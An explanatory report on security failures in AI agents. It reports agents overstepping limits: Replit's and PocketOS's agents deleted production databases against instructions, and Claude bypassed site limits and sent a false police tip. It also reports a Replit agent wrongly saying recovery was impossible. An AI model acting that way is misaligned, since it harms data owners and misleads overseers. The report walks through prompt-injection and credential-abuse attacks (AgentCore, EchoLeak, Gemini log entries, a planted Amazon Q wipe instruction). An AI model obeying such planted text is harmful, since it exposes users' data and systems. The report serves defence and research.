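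The credentials also worked outside AgentCore, on the attacker's own computer, so the attacker could send API requests straight to AWS without involving the first agent's model. These requests bypassed the company's standing instructions to that agent, any detector that screened its input and any approval prompt in its loop, because all of these act on the agent's conversation. Only the role's policies still limited which operations the attacker could perform.

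Cornelißen says only the chat message is new and the rest is a pattern cloud teams have known for years. In 2019, an attacker used a misconfigured firewall at the bank Capital One to obtain a server's temporary credentials from a similar metadata service, and took data on about 106 million people. Later that year, AWS introduced a more secure version of that service for its ordinary rented servers.

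### The role that set the damage

According to Zenity, AgentCore's default role covered all AgentCore resources in the AWS region (a geographic group of data centres). Stolen credentials for a narrow role would have exposed only one agent. The table puts Cornelißen's list of the permissions in plain words.

| What the default role allowed | What Zenity's researchers did with it |
|---|---|
| Listing the groups of logs | Found every agent in the region and the identifiers of their memory stores |
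| Reading all stored software images | Downloaded other agents' source code and any files packed with it |
| Invoking any agent | Called internal agents that were never meant to be public |
| Listing users, sessions and events | Read private conversations |
| Creating and deleting events | Altered conversation histories and long-term memory |
| Reading stored secrets | Obtained keys for outside services connected to the agents |

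Write access to memory could make the attack last, because a planted memory stays until someone removes it, while temporary credentials expire within hours. Zenity's researchers added entries that made other agents take further instructions from the attacker before every reply. To an employee, the agent would still look like the company's usual assistant.

The effect of the permission to invoke other agents can be written down. Let R_i be the calls that agent i's role permits directly, and N_i the set of agents that i may invoke. An attacker who controls agent i can reach at most

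reach(i) = R_i ∪ ⋃_{j∈N_i} reach(j).

If the default role lets every agent invoke all the others in the region, each agent can do, directly or through another, anything that any of them is allowed to do. Suppose the hypothetical company adds a public agent that answers questions about opening hours and needs no access to storage. Under the old default role, a stranger who took over that agent could invoke the internal assistant, whose role permits it to delete any of the 40 buckets. A narrower role that didn't let the public agent invoke other agents would prevent this.

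This is an upper limit because the internal assistant might refuse the stranger's request. Reading the assistant's memory or source code does not require its cooperation.

Shared access also means that an attacker who takes over one agent can reach all the others. If a company runs 20 agents and an attacker has an independent 2% chance of taking over each, the chance of taking over at least one is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. Under the old default role, each agent's risk was therefore about 33%, instead of the 2% it would be with separate roles.

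### Agent God Mode

Unit 42 had already published a similar finding about AgentCore's roles. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’* credits the finding to Ori Hadad and dates it 8 April 2026. Hadad studied the AgentCore starter toolkit, which lets a developer launch an agent with one command. The command creates the agent's runtime, a memory store, a place to store its software image and an execution role.

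The role used wildcards, policy symbols that stand for every resource of a given kind. An agent with this role could read or alter any agent's memory in the account, invoke any agent, and download any software image, including those of programs unrelated to agents. Unit 42 called the result "Agent God Mode".

Unit 42 assumed that the attacker already controlled one agent and examined how far that control extended, whereas Zenity also demonstrated a way to gain initial access. An attacker has to know a memory store's long identifier before reading the store, but the same role could download the other agent's software image, and Unit 42 found the identifier in a file inside it.

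A different permission let the agent use any code interpreter in the account. A code interpreter is an isolated environment where an agent runs programs it has written, and on AgentCore it has its own role. An agent barred from a database could therefore read it by running code in an interpreter whose role had read access. The interpreter would be the deputy in *The Confused Deputy*'s terms. This works only if the account contains an interpreter with permissions the agent lacks.

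Torkura (2026), in *AgentCore or AgentSore*, reproduced the finding in June. His company, Mitigant, sells software that runs safe versions of known attacks in customers' accounts. He set up an attacking agent with the broad role and a victim agent beside it, and all four paths (image, memory, interpreter and invocation) worked. The scenario took about four minutes, mostly to create the agents, and the attack itself took under a minute. One request to the victim's memory returned customer conversations, revenue figures and passwords for other services. Because Mitigant had created the victim for the test, the result shows what kinds of data a memory store can reveal but doesn't show what real companies keep there.

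Torkura also examined what a defender could see afterwards. By default, CloudTrail recorded operations that manage AgentCore resources, but not memory reads and writes, interpreter use or agent invocations. Customers have to turn on a separate category of logging to record those. Even then, the log omitted the contents, so a defender could prove that one agent had written to another's memory but could not see what it wrote.

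A company that ran a public agent under the broad role without the extra logging cannot use CloudTrail to rule out that someone read its agents' memories. Because the default log omits the relevant events, the absence of known victims is weak evidence of safety.

### What AWS changed

AWS received Unit 42's report before either of Zenity's. The table combines the two companies' timelines.

| Date | Event |
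|---|---|
| 17 November 2025 | Unit 42 reports its findings to AWS |
| 25 December 2025 | Zenity reports that a chat can obtain an agent's credentials |
| 12 January 2026 | Zenity reports the broad default role |
| 28 January 2026 | AWS sends Unit 42 clarifications about its findings |
| 14 February 2026 | AgentCore begins to require a session token for metadata requests, and newly deployed agents start with this protection |
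| 25 February 2026 | AWS tells Zenity that it is working on the cause, with the default role still unchanged |
| 8 April 2026 | Unit 42 publishes Agent God Mode |
| 12 April 2026 | AWS closes Zenity's first report as "informative" |
| 22 June 2026 | Zenity tests again and finds the role's permissions unchanged |
| 29 September 2026 | Zenity finds the role much narrower |
| 8 October 2026 | Zenity publishes AgentCorruption |

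The February change came 51 days after Zenity's first report. It requires a program in the microVM to obtain a session token before the metadata service responds. Trend Micro's *Require MMDSv2 for AgentCore Runtime* says this significantly reduces the risk of unauthorised access. Some risk remains because the agent itself has to be able to get credentials, and AWS still warns customers that code in the microVM can get them.

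Zenity may not deserve sole credit for this change. According to Mark0, Unit 42 had also found, in *Cracks in the Bedrock*, that the metadata service didn't require a token.

AWS took longer to fix the role, narrowing it at some point between Zenity's tests of 22 June and 29 September, 161 to 260 days after Zenity reported it. The new version no longer let an agent invoke other agents, read private conversations or fetch keys from AWS's secrets store, and AWS also restricted several other permissions. Roles belong to the customer's account, so the narrower default may not change roles that customers created earlier. A company that launched its agents in the spring would need to check their roles.

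Other flaws have exposed the same credentials. In late September 2026, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) described two flaws in AgentCore's software development kit that could let attackers run commands in an agent's sandbox. AWS can fix each flaw once somebody reports it, but a role with narrow permissions limits the damage from all of them, including those that nobody has found yet.

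### "Expected and documented behavior"

AWS did not accept that Zenity had found a vulnerability. Its spokesperson told the news sites CSO Online and The Next Web that the research showed "expected and documented behavior".

The documentation largely supports the second adjective. A version of AWS's credentials page from AgentCore's preview period, which ended before Zenity's first report, already contained the warning. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* makes customers responsible for preventing prompt injection and for controlling access through IAM. It also tells them not to use automatically generated policies in production.

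AWS told Unit 42 that the toolkit's roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to the toolkit's documentation that the roles were for development and testing. Torkura notes that AWS now steers users to a newer command-line tool, but AWS's guidance includes the same warning about the policies this tool creates.

AWS and the researchers agree on most of the facts but disagree about who should bear the risk of a default that AWS itself considers unfit for production. A developer who launches an agent with one command may never read the page on permissions, and a test agent can become the production agent a month later without anything forcing the developer to replace the role. SQL injection declined only after safer defaults reached ordinary programmers, and the case for safe defaults is at least as strong here. AWS's decision to narrow the role suggests that it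 saw some merit in this argument, even though it called the earlier behaviour expected.

AWS advises that an agent's execution role should have no more privileges than those who can invoke the agent, which is hard to apply to public agents. A member of the public has no privileges in the company's account, so a public agent that followed this rule strictly could not use anything there. In practice, the company's website usually invokes the agent on the visitor's behalf. Because the website's identity has privileges, the arrangement can technically satisfy the rule even though a stranger writes the prompt.

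AWS treated a different problem in the same toolkit as an ordinary vulnerability, assigning it a CVE number and fixing it in version 0.1.13. AWS's bulletin *CVE-2026-4269* (16 March 2026) describes a missing check on who owned a storage bucket. An outsider could have inserted code while the toolkit was building an agent, and that code would then have run in AgentCore.

The two problems got different treatment because the missing check was a coding mistake, whereas the broad role granted the access its policy specified. Many companies find out what to repair by scanning their systems for software with CVE numbers. Such a scan could find an outdated copy of the toolkit but would miss the role, which has no CVE number, even though the role could expose every agent in the account.

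The researchers have a commercial interest in how their findings sound. Zenity (2025) announced a security product for AgentCore on 2 December 2025, 23 days before it first reported the metadata problem to AWS. Unit 42 ends its article with a list of Palo Alto Networks products that address the risks it describes. Such companies have reason to study platforms their customers use, to choose alarming names for what they find and to present the worst configuration as the normal one. AWS has an opposing incentive to describe a weakness as a customer's mistake.

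These interests affect the framing more than the findings. AWS confirmed in its statement that the toolkit's roles violated least privilege, and in its documentation that code in the microVM can obtain credentials. Neither side has published how many production agents ran under the broad role, which would help most in judging how serious the problem was.

### Logs that the assistant explains

Google's Gemini Cloud Assist helps engineers run their Google Cloud accounts and can explain log entries in plain language. In September 2025, the security company Tenable disclosed that an outsider could give the assistant instructions through those entries.

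Tenable's researchers got Cloud Assist to follow instructions placed in a log entry. A public web service logs details of each request it receives, and the sender's software supplies some of those details, so anyone on the internet can write a little text into a company's logs without an account or password. When an engineer asked Cloud Assist to explain the entry, the model read the sender's text along with the rest.

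In Tenable's demonstration, the assistant's explanation included a link to a page that an attacker could use to collect passwords. An engineer would see the link in an answer from Google's assistant, inside Google's own console, which makes it far more convincing than a link in an unexpected email. Tenable also warned that the assistant could look up the account's resources and weaknesses in its permissions, so an attacker might have it put those details into a link that would send them out of the account when the engineer clicked.

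Google responded by no longer displaying active links in its explanations of logs. This blocks the route Tenable had used to extract data, but it can't by itself stop a log entry from influencing the explanation. A stranger might still cause the assistant to describe an attack as harmless traffic, leading the engineer to make the wrong decision without clicking on anything.

The invented company has the same weakness in its access logs. The assistant reads them to find out which buckets are in use, and some of the entries come from outsiders' requests. Administrators may protect only the support queue, thinking of it as the channel through which outsiders write to the assistant.

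### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions by searching a user's email, files and chats. In June 2025, the startup Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack that could take data from Copilot without requiring the user to do anything beyond their ordinary work.

The attacker sent the user an email that contained instructions for the assistant. The user didn't have to open it. When the user later asked Copilot about a related subject, its search could retrieve the email along with confidential documents and add them all to the model's context. The model then followed the email's instructions and put confidential data in the web address of an image. The user's software automatically requested the image, which sent the data outside the company.

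Several safeguards had to fail for the attack to work. Microsoft's detector for injected instructions missed the email, and a filter meant to remove outside links missed the kind Aim used. The application accepted images only from approved sites, but these included Microsoft services that could pass a request on to the attacker. Each safeguard was sensible by itself, but Aim's researchers could study them one after another and look for a gap in each, as the adaptive attackers did in the laboratory tests.

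Microsoft rated the flaw critical, listed it as CVE-2025-32711 and repaired it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The company said the flaw had affected no customers.

In this case, Copilot searched with the user's permissions, as its designers intended, and the user was entitled to read every document it found, so its role was not excessive. A narrower role would have reduced the loss only by making Copilot less useful. Copilot met all three conditions of Willison's lethal trifecta.

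### A path without an injected prompt

In July 2026, the data security company Varonis disclosed a flaw in Google's Dialogflow CX, which companies use to build agents that serve customers by chat and telephone. Varonis found that an attacker with permission to edit one agent could reach others without injecting a prompt.

Unlike the stranger in Zenity's chat, this attacker must first hold the edit permission, either as a member of staff or by taking over an account. The permission may look harmless to the administrator who grants it. A company might give it to a contractor who writes the replies for one agent, because it assumes the worst outcome would be a badly behaved agent.

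The attack did not require manipulating the model, so no improvement to the model would have prevented it. Benchmarks that measure how often a model follows malicious instructions would not have revealed the flaw either.

### Which part failed

These cases are easier to compare when divided into three possible failures. The model fails when it follows text that should not direct it. Isolation fails when data or control crosses a boundary that should have stopped it, such as the edge of a microVM or a chat window. Permissions fail when a role allows more than the agent's job requires.

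| Case | Model | Isolation | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCorruption | Handed its credentials to a stranger who asked | Credentials could leave the microVM and worked elsewhere | The default role covered every agent in the region |
| Agent God Mode | Not tested, since the attacker already controls an agent | Software images revealed the identifiers of memory stores | Wildcards covered every agent in the account |
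| Gemini Cloud Assist | Followed instructions in a log entry | Links in an answer could carry data out | The assistant could look up the account's resources |
| EchoLeak | Followed instructions in an email | An image request carried data out | No excess, because Copilot had the user's own access |
| Dialogflow CX | Not involved | One agent's editor could reach other agents | The edit permission had effects beyond the agent it named |

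The isolation and permissions columns are harder to separate than the first column. Zenity describes the exposure of credentials as an isolation failure, while AWS describes it as normal behaviour that customers should allow for when they write permissions. By AWS's definition, the microVM worked because no code escaped, but the credentials did, and the distinction makes no practical difference to the company that owns the data.

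This division helps in choosing a fix. In the AgentCorruption case, a model that refused the request would have stopped that attempt, and so might a network rule that let the agent contact only approved addresses. AWS recommends such rules, but they can leak. Unit 42 had earlier got data out of an AgentCore sandbox by hiding it in the lookups that translate website names into network addresses. A role with narrow permissions would still have let the attacker obtain the credentials, but it would have kept the other agents safe.

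The useful fix for EchoLeak was to restrict how data could leave Copilot. If Copilot can't load images from outside addresses, it has one less way to send data to a stranger, regardless of what the malicious email causes it to write. But it's impossible to block every route out of an assistant whose job includes sending messages.

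## Incidents and measurements outside the laboratory

The researchers' demonstrations on live platforms caused no known losses to customers. Companies that use agents for ordinary work have lost databases and hours of service, and the best-documented cases involved no attacker.

### The altered Amazon Q extension

In July 2025, an outsider planted a destructive instruction in an Amazon product and came close to causing serious losses. The product, the Amazon Q Developer extension, adds Amazon's coding assistant to Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor. Its source code is public, but only people and programs with the right credentials can change it.

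AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (AWS-2025-015, 2025) reports that an intruder used a GitHub token to add code to the extension's public repository. The extension's build system held the token, which gave it more access than it needed. The release process automatically included the code in version 1.84.0, which went out to users.

The intruder designed the code to run when a developer opened the editor and to pass an instruction to Amazon Q's command-line assistant. According to Information Security Buzz, the instruction was to erase the developer's files and then delete storage buckets, servers and user accounts in AWS. The assistant would have used whatever AWS credentials the developer kept on the machine, so if they were an administrator's, it could have deleted everything in a company's account.

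AWS found that a syntax error had kept the code from working and that no customer's systems had changed. *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), an entry by the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, rates the flaw as medium severity, at 5.1 out of 10. Mali Gorantla, a co-founder of the security company PointGuard AI, attributed the outcome to "luck, not design". AWS's explanation supports him, because the error was in the intruder's code and AWS credits no safeguard with stopping it. The error also stopped the instruction before it reached the model, so nobody learned whether the model would have followed it.

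In the first version of its bulletin on the incident, AWS wrote that researchers had reported a potentially unapproved modification that someone had "attempted", and that the issue had affected no end users. Within two days, AWS updated the bulletin to acknowledge that users had received the malicious code.

### Two deleted databases

Also in July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes to live systems. Fortune (2025), citing his social media posts, reports that the agent still deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent evidently had permission to delete the database during the freeze.

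Lemkin recovered the data through a rollback, although the agent had told him a rollback wouldn't work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the platform would automatically keep development databases separate from production ones, which hold the data a business runs on.

A similar deletion on 24 April 2026 is better documented because both the customer and the cloud provider described it. PocketOS is a small company that makes software for rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the code editor Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the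 agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless explicitly asked. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, and that volume held the production database.

Nobody had given the agent a credential for this, but it found a Railway token in a file on the user's machine. Crane said his company had created the token for routine work on domain names and hadn't known that it could delete production data. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and confirms that the token covered the customer's entire account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but he concedes that its token creation process didn't make the choice obvious.

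This case raises the upper limit on what an attacker can reach. On a developer's machine, the limit includes every call permitted by the agent's execution role or by any credential the agent can find. If the engineer in the invented company keeps an old administrator's key in a project folder, giving the assistant a narrow role offers little protection.

The deletion took nine seconds and appeared to erase the backups too, leaving PocketOS with a usable copy from three months earlier. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back. He says the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate copies at another site.

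Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that Crane blamed Railway more than Cursor because Railway's API deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. Railway accepted much of this criticism. Its web dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted immediately. Railway has since given API users the same 48 hours and delayed the deletion of backups too. These changes apply to every deletion, so they would also help if a hostile ticket prompted one.

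Much of the press coverage quoted the model's apparent confession that it had "violated every principle". A model writes such an explanation afterwards from the text of the conversation, so the explanation may not describe what caused the action. Agents' accounts of their own work can be unreliable, as the Replit agent's false statement about the rollback showed. The token's scope and the API call that Railway received are better evidence.

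### Outages that Amazon attributes to people

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that AWS had suffered two outages involving its own AI tools. According to Reuters' summary of the report, one interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours in December 2025, after engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the disruption had affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking AWS spending, in one of its 39 regions, and had prompted no customer inquiries. It then made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder quotes a narrower denial, that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service".

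The two explanations of the December outage are compatible. The engineer had "broader permissions than expected", as Amazon told the Financial Times, and an agent may have used them in a way the engineer didn't intend. Amazon correctly argues that the same role could have caused the same outage with any tool or by hand, but an engineer working by hand might not have chosen to delete a live environment. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Testing that would require separate figures for agents and people on outages per thousand changes, which Amazon's public statement doesn't include.

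The same disagreement came up in March, after outages of Amazon's website and app. According to Fortune (2026), internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC reported that someone had removed the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Amazon said that only one incident had involved AI and that its cause was unrelated to AI. Outsiders can't tell whether the reference was removed because it was wrong or to conceal a finding.

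### Unintended actions on real websites

Agents also sometimes work around restrictions they meet during a task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which Claude did this on other organisations' websites. Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits on its own page-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description.

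Anthropic judged that these cases had "minimal real-world impact". It notified the agencies, and *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that it also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic didn't name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders can't check its judgement of the harm. Anthropic's report is still strong evidence that such behaviour occurs, because the company had little to gain from inventing it.

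TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists more serious breaches from last summer, involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot. Most of them happened during cybersecurity tests in which the developers had given the models hacking tasks, so they are weaker evidence of how an assistant would behave in an ordinary job, such as clearing out old storage.

### Planted instructions on the public web

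Case reports can't show how often agents encounter hostile text. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. Their sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, individual websites or servers). The researchers reviewed the 27,860 matches, partly by grouping similar ones, and confirmed 12,075 (43%) as injections. Many of the others were harmless, such as tutorials about prompt injection.

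The confirmed instances were on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. That is about one page in 124,000, so an agent that read 1,000 random pages a day would come across one roughly every four months. Two search services for internet-connected machines, Censys and Shodan, supplied another 3,312 instances. The table shows the apparent aims of all 15,387 instances, some of which had more than one.

| Apparent aim | Instances | Hosts |
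|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the model's output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Identify AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Manipulate reputations | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

The share that counts as harmful depends on the definition. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption, reputation manipulation and data theft as offensive. By that definition, 58% to 68% of the instances are offensive, depending on how far the categories overlap. But the most common template is an instruction to return random numbers. The disruption category includes only 157 attempts to trigger damaging commands, such as deleting a database. These and the 13 attempts at data theft make up at most 1.1% of the total.

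In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had placed 81% of the prompt injections on their own pages, often to deter software that collects web content. Only 1.8% came from users, for example in comments, and these are the closest equivalent to a customer's ticket.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested how often 13 models followed injected instructions, across 5,200 trials. Compliance was highest, at 8%, among smaller models that received a page as plain text. It was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure. The models were summarising pages, so these rates don't measure how often an agent would carry out a damaging tool call.

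Google searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages, for prompt injections. It matched common phrases, had its Gemini model classify the results and then had people check them. Most of what it found was pranks, search-engine marketing, guidance for AI summaries or attempts to keep agents away. The few attempts at data theft were unsophisticated. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the counts, so the increase could have been from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

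In a separate study, the security company Forcepoint said that templates shared across several websites "suggest organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation," as quoted in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. But shared wording is weak evidence of a criminal campaign. In Khodayari's data, 54 templates account for 95% of all instances, and many of those are pranks or defensive notices that site owners could have copied from one another.

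### Telemetry and tools for sale

Security firms also use telemetry, the data that their products collect from customers' systems. It can reveal attacks that no web archive contains, but only those that target customers and that the product recognises. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes injections observed on real websites, including a scam page with instructions meant to get AI advertising reviewers to approve it. The security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text intended to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. Such pages show criminal intent, but proof of a loss would have to come from a victim.

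Criminals may also target the tools that agents use, as the Amazon Q intruder did. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company ESET saw a large rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets in public repositories. Such a count can rise because criminals publish more of these toolsets, because everyone publishes more toolsets, or because detection improves.

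In July 2026, the email security company Proofpoint reported that sellers on closed criminal forums were advertising tools for indirect prompt injection, with prices starting at about $150 a month. The tools produce emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages that contain hidden instructions. A calendar invitation can be effective because some software adds it to the calendar before the recipient accepts it, and an assistant may then summarise it.

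Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* calls the techniques experimental and doubts whether agents would process one of the PDF examples as its maker intended. It suggests that the techniques have been slow to catch on because criminals still do well by deceiving people directly. Later trade coverage adds little independent evidence. Underhill's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) relies on Proofpoint and notes that the company had not established that exploitation was widespread.

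An advertisement shows that the seller expects buyers, but not that anyone has bought the tool or that it works. Sophos, another security company, has seen more forum posts seeking AI specialists, including prompt engineers, since January 2026. Those posts mostly concern using AI to deceive people, which is different from attacking a company's agent. Sophos also found that only a limited number of criminals use generative AI in their own toolkits.

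### How incidents escape the count

Accidents are much easier to notice than theft. PocketOS's customers couldn't use its service, so the company had to explain. If an assistant had copied the same database to a stranger, everything would have kept working. Let M be the true number of accidents and A the true number of successful attacks, and let d_M and d_A be the shares of each that become public. The published counts are then O_M = M·d_M and O_A = A·d_A, which gives

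M/A = (O_M/O_A) × (d_A/d_M).

Suppose the public record contains nine accidents for every attack. If 30% of accidents become public but only 2% of attacks do, the true ratio of accidents to attacks is 9 × 0.02/0.30 = 0.6, so attacks are more common. These percentages are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

Even a company that keeps full records can miss an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. The search found three, but in August Anthropic discovered a fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts the search had overlooked. Anthropic then screened about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no further cases as severe. The invented company would have far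 less to search, because CloudTrail doesn't record the text that led to a deletion.

A victim could therefore mistake an attack for an accident. If a hostile ticket caused the assistant to delete the tax records, the company might conclude that the assistant had misunderstood the engineer and never look at the ticket.

The way incidents are published further distorts the record. Lemkin and Crane run their own businesses and told their stories on social media, whereas an engineer at a large company would usually need permission to post about an incident. First reports also tend to persist after better information comes out. The OECD monitor's summary of the PocketOS incident, which is labelled as AI-generated, still lists "significant data loss", although Railway says it recovered everything.

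Khodayari's review showed how many matches were genuine, but reviewing matches cannot show how many injections the scan missed because they used none of the 3,963 phrases. A false report that a project has ended, for example, would contain no suspicious wording. Common Crawl also leaves out pages that require a login, and it contains no private email, support tickets or cloud logs. The invented company can therefore learn very little about its own support queue from the scans.

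### Attacks or accidents

Three of the cloud and database cases ended in a confirmed loss: Lemkin's database, PocketOS's 30-hour outage and the interruption of Cost Explorer. Nobody has reported hostile text in any of them, and the Amazon Q intruder caused no known loss. So far, the public evidence suggests that misread or badly executed requests, combined with broad permissions, have caused more confirmed damage than hostile text has. Such accidents are unsurprising, given that agents overstepped in 19.2% of laboratory runs.

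This conclusion is moderately firm for deletions and outages. Victims notice a missing database whatever the cause, so many injected deletions would probably have left more unexplained losses. The mismatched credential can also explain PocketOS's case without an attacker. But three cases are too few to estimate a ratio, and two of them involve companies with a stake in how the public understands the cause.

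The evidence is hardly enough to estimate how often attackers steal data through assistants. Researchers have shown that such theft can work without the victim noticing, so the absence of confirmed victims could mean either that these thefts are rare or that they are common but undetected. Proofpoint's findings suggest that most criminals hadn't adopted the method by July 2026, though they may do so as the tools improve.

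The part permissions played is clearer because the companies acknowledged it. AWS found an over-broad GitHub token behind the altered extension, Railway found an account-wide token behind the PocketOS deletion, and Amazon blamed a misconfigured role for the Cost Explorer outage. In each case, a narrower credential would have prevented or reduced the damage or risk, whether the cause was an intruder or a mistake.

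## Experimental permission designs and their test results

In the Amazon Q, PocketOS and Cost Explorer cases, a credential allowed much more than the job required. Administrators can write narrow roles, but they write them before anyone types a request, so a role that covers all of an engineer's work is too broad for most single tasks. Several research prototypes instead set permissions for each task, and software outside the model checks every tool call against those permissions.

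Let R be the calls that the execution role permits, as before, and A(P) the calls that a task policy P allows. Whatever text has influenced the model, the agent can carry out only the calls in

R ∩ A(P).

With only its role's permissions, the fictional company's assistant can delete 40 buckets. The standing rule that protects every bucket opened in the past 90 days reduces that to 9, and a task policy that names the 6 unused buckets reduces it to those 6. A hostile ticket could still make the assistant skip some deletions, but the assistant couldn't delete the other 34 buckets even if the model obeyed the ticket completely.

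Getting the six names is the hard part, because nobody had them when the engineer made the request. The prototypes differ in who or what supplies such details and in how much the tickets may influence those details.

### Permissions attached to resources

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) defines permissions over the resources an agent can reach instead of over its tools. Each permission pairs a resource with an action such as read, write or create. Resources form trees. In a calendar, a year contains months and a month contains days, so permission to read June 2026 covers every day in June but not July. It doesn't allow the agent to create an event. A storage tree could run from the account to its buckets and their files, with deletion as a separate action.

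When the agent makes a call, AC4A intercepts it and looks up which permissions the call needs. It then subtracts those the user has granted:

Remaining = Need \ (Have₁ ∪ Have₂ ∪ … ∪ Have_k).

AC4A allows the call only if nothing remains after the subtraction. Suppose the engineer has granted permission to delete the six unused buckets, and the assistant tries to delete the bucket that holds the tax records. That bucket remains, so AC4A blocks the call and shows the engineer which permission was missing.

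The same grants apply to browser agents. A configuration file links parts of a web page to resources, and AC4A hides the parts the agent isn't permitted to use before the agent sees the page. This could be useful for cloud consoles, where a browser agent typically works in the engineer's session with all of the engineer's access.

AC4A guarantees that even a malicious agent stays within the granted permissions, provided that developers have correctly mapped each call to the resources it touches and the user has granted the right permissions. Sharma and Grossman consider these mappings the most significant practical limitation. They wrote a working mapping file for Outlook's web calendar without Microsoft's help, but a redesign of the page could break it, and any element the file doesn't mention stays visible to the agent.

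The user can write permissions by hand or have a model propose them. In the most permissive setting, "YOLO", a model adds whatever permission the agent lacks, so the user's only protection is a log.

Sharma and Grossman evaluated AC4A in two demonstrations, one with a record of tic-tac-toe games and one with a flight booking that involved Outlook, Expedia and a payment wallet. AC4A blocked the agent from reading July data when it had permission only for June, and from reading a credit card. Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests by hand and did not measure attack success, task completion or delay. The demonstrations show that the checks can work on real websites, but not how much time people would spend granting permissions.

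### Rules about users, tools and data

An attribute-based rule allows or refuses a call according to properties of the person, the tool and the data, so it doesn't need a list of buckets. For example, a rule could permit a deletion when the engineer's team owns the bucket and nobody has opened it for 90 days.

*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for rules of this kind. An administrator writes the rules in a small policy language or fills in forms. A client in the agent sends each tool call to a central server, which allows the call, refuses it or passes it to a person. Adding the client to an existing agent takes about ten lines of code. The rules can refer to earlier calls in the session, so they can catch harmful sequences, such as reading one customer's invoice and then writing to another customer.

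AgentGuard can also have a language model judge a call. Unlike a fixed rule, which gives the same answer every time, a model may misjudge a call or follow hostile text that it reads while judging, so a company should know whether a rule or a model protects a given operation. Luo and colleagues report no experiments, so AgentGuard's error rate and added delay are unknown.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, address the objection that nobody has time to write a policy for every request. In their system, a language model drafts the policy, and ordinary software enforces it. The engineer's request might go as follows:

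1. The policy model sees only the engineer's sentence and the list of tools. It allows the assistant to list buckets and to read access dates and tickets. It allows no deletions, because it has no names yet.
2. The assistant gathers its evidence, and the policy model proposes a new policy that also allows deletion of six named buckets.
3. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the new policy P′ with the old policy P. If A(P′) ⊆ A(P), the change only removes permissions and takes effect automatically. Here it adds six, so somebody must approve it.
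4. The engineer checks the six names. After approval, Progent allows those deletions and blocks all others.

Progent guarantees that the set of allowed calls can only shrink between approvals, even if a ticket has misled the policy model, but it doesn't guarantee that the set is right. If the first policy had allowed deletion of any bucket, limiting deletion to six buckets would have counted as a reduction, and Progent would have applied it without showing anyone their names. It is therefore much safer to start with a policy that allows no deletions than one that allows deletion of all 40 buckets.

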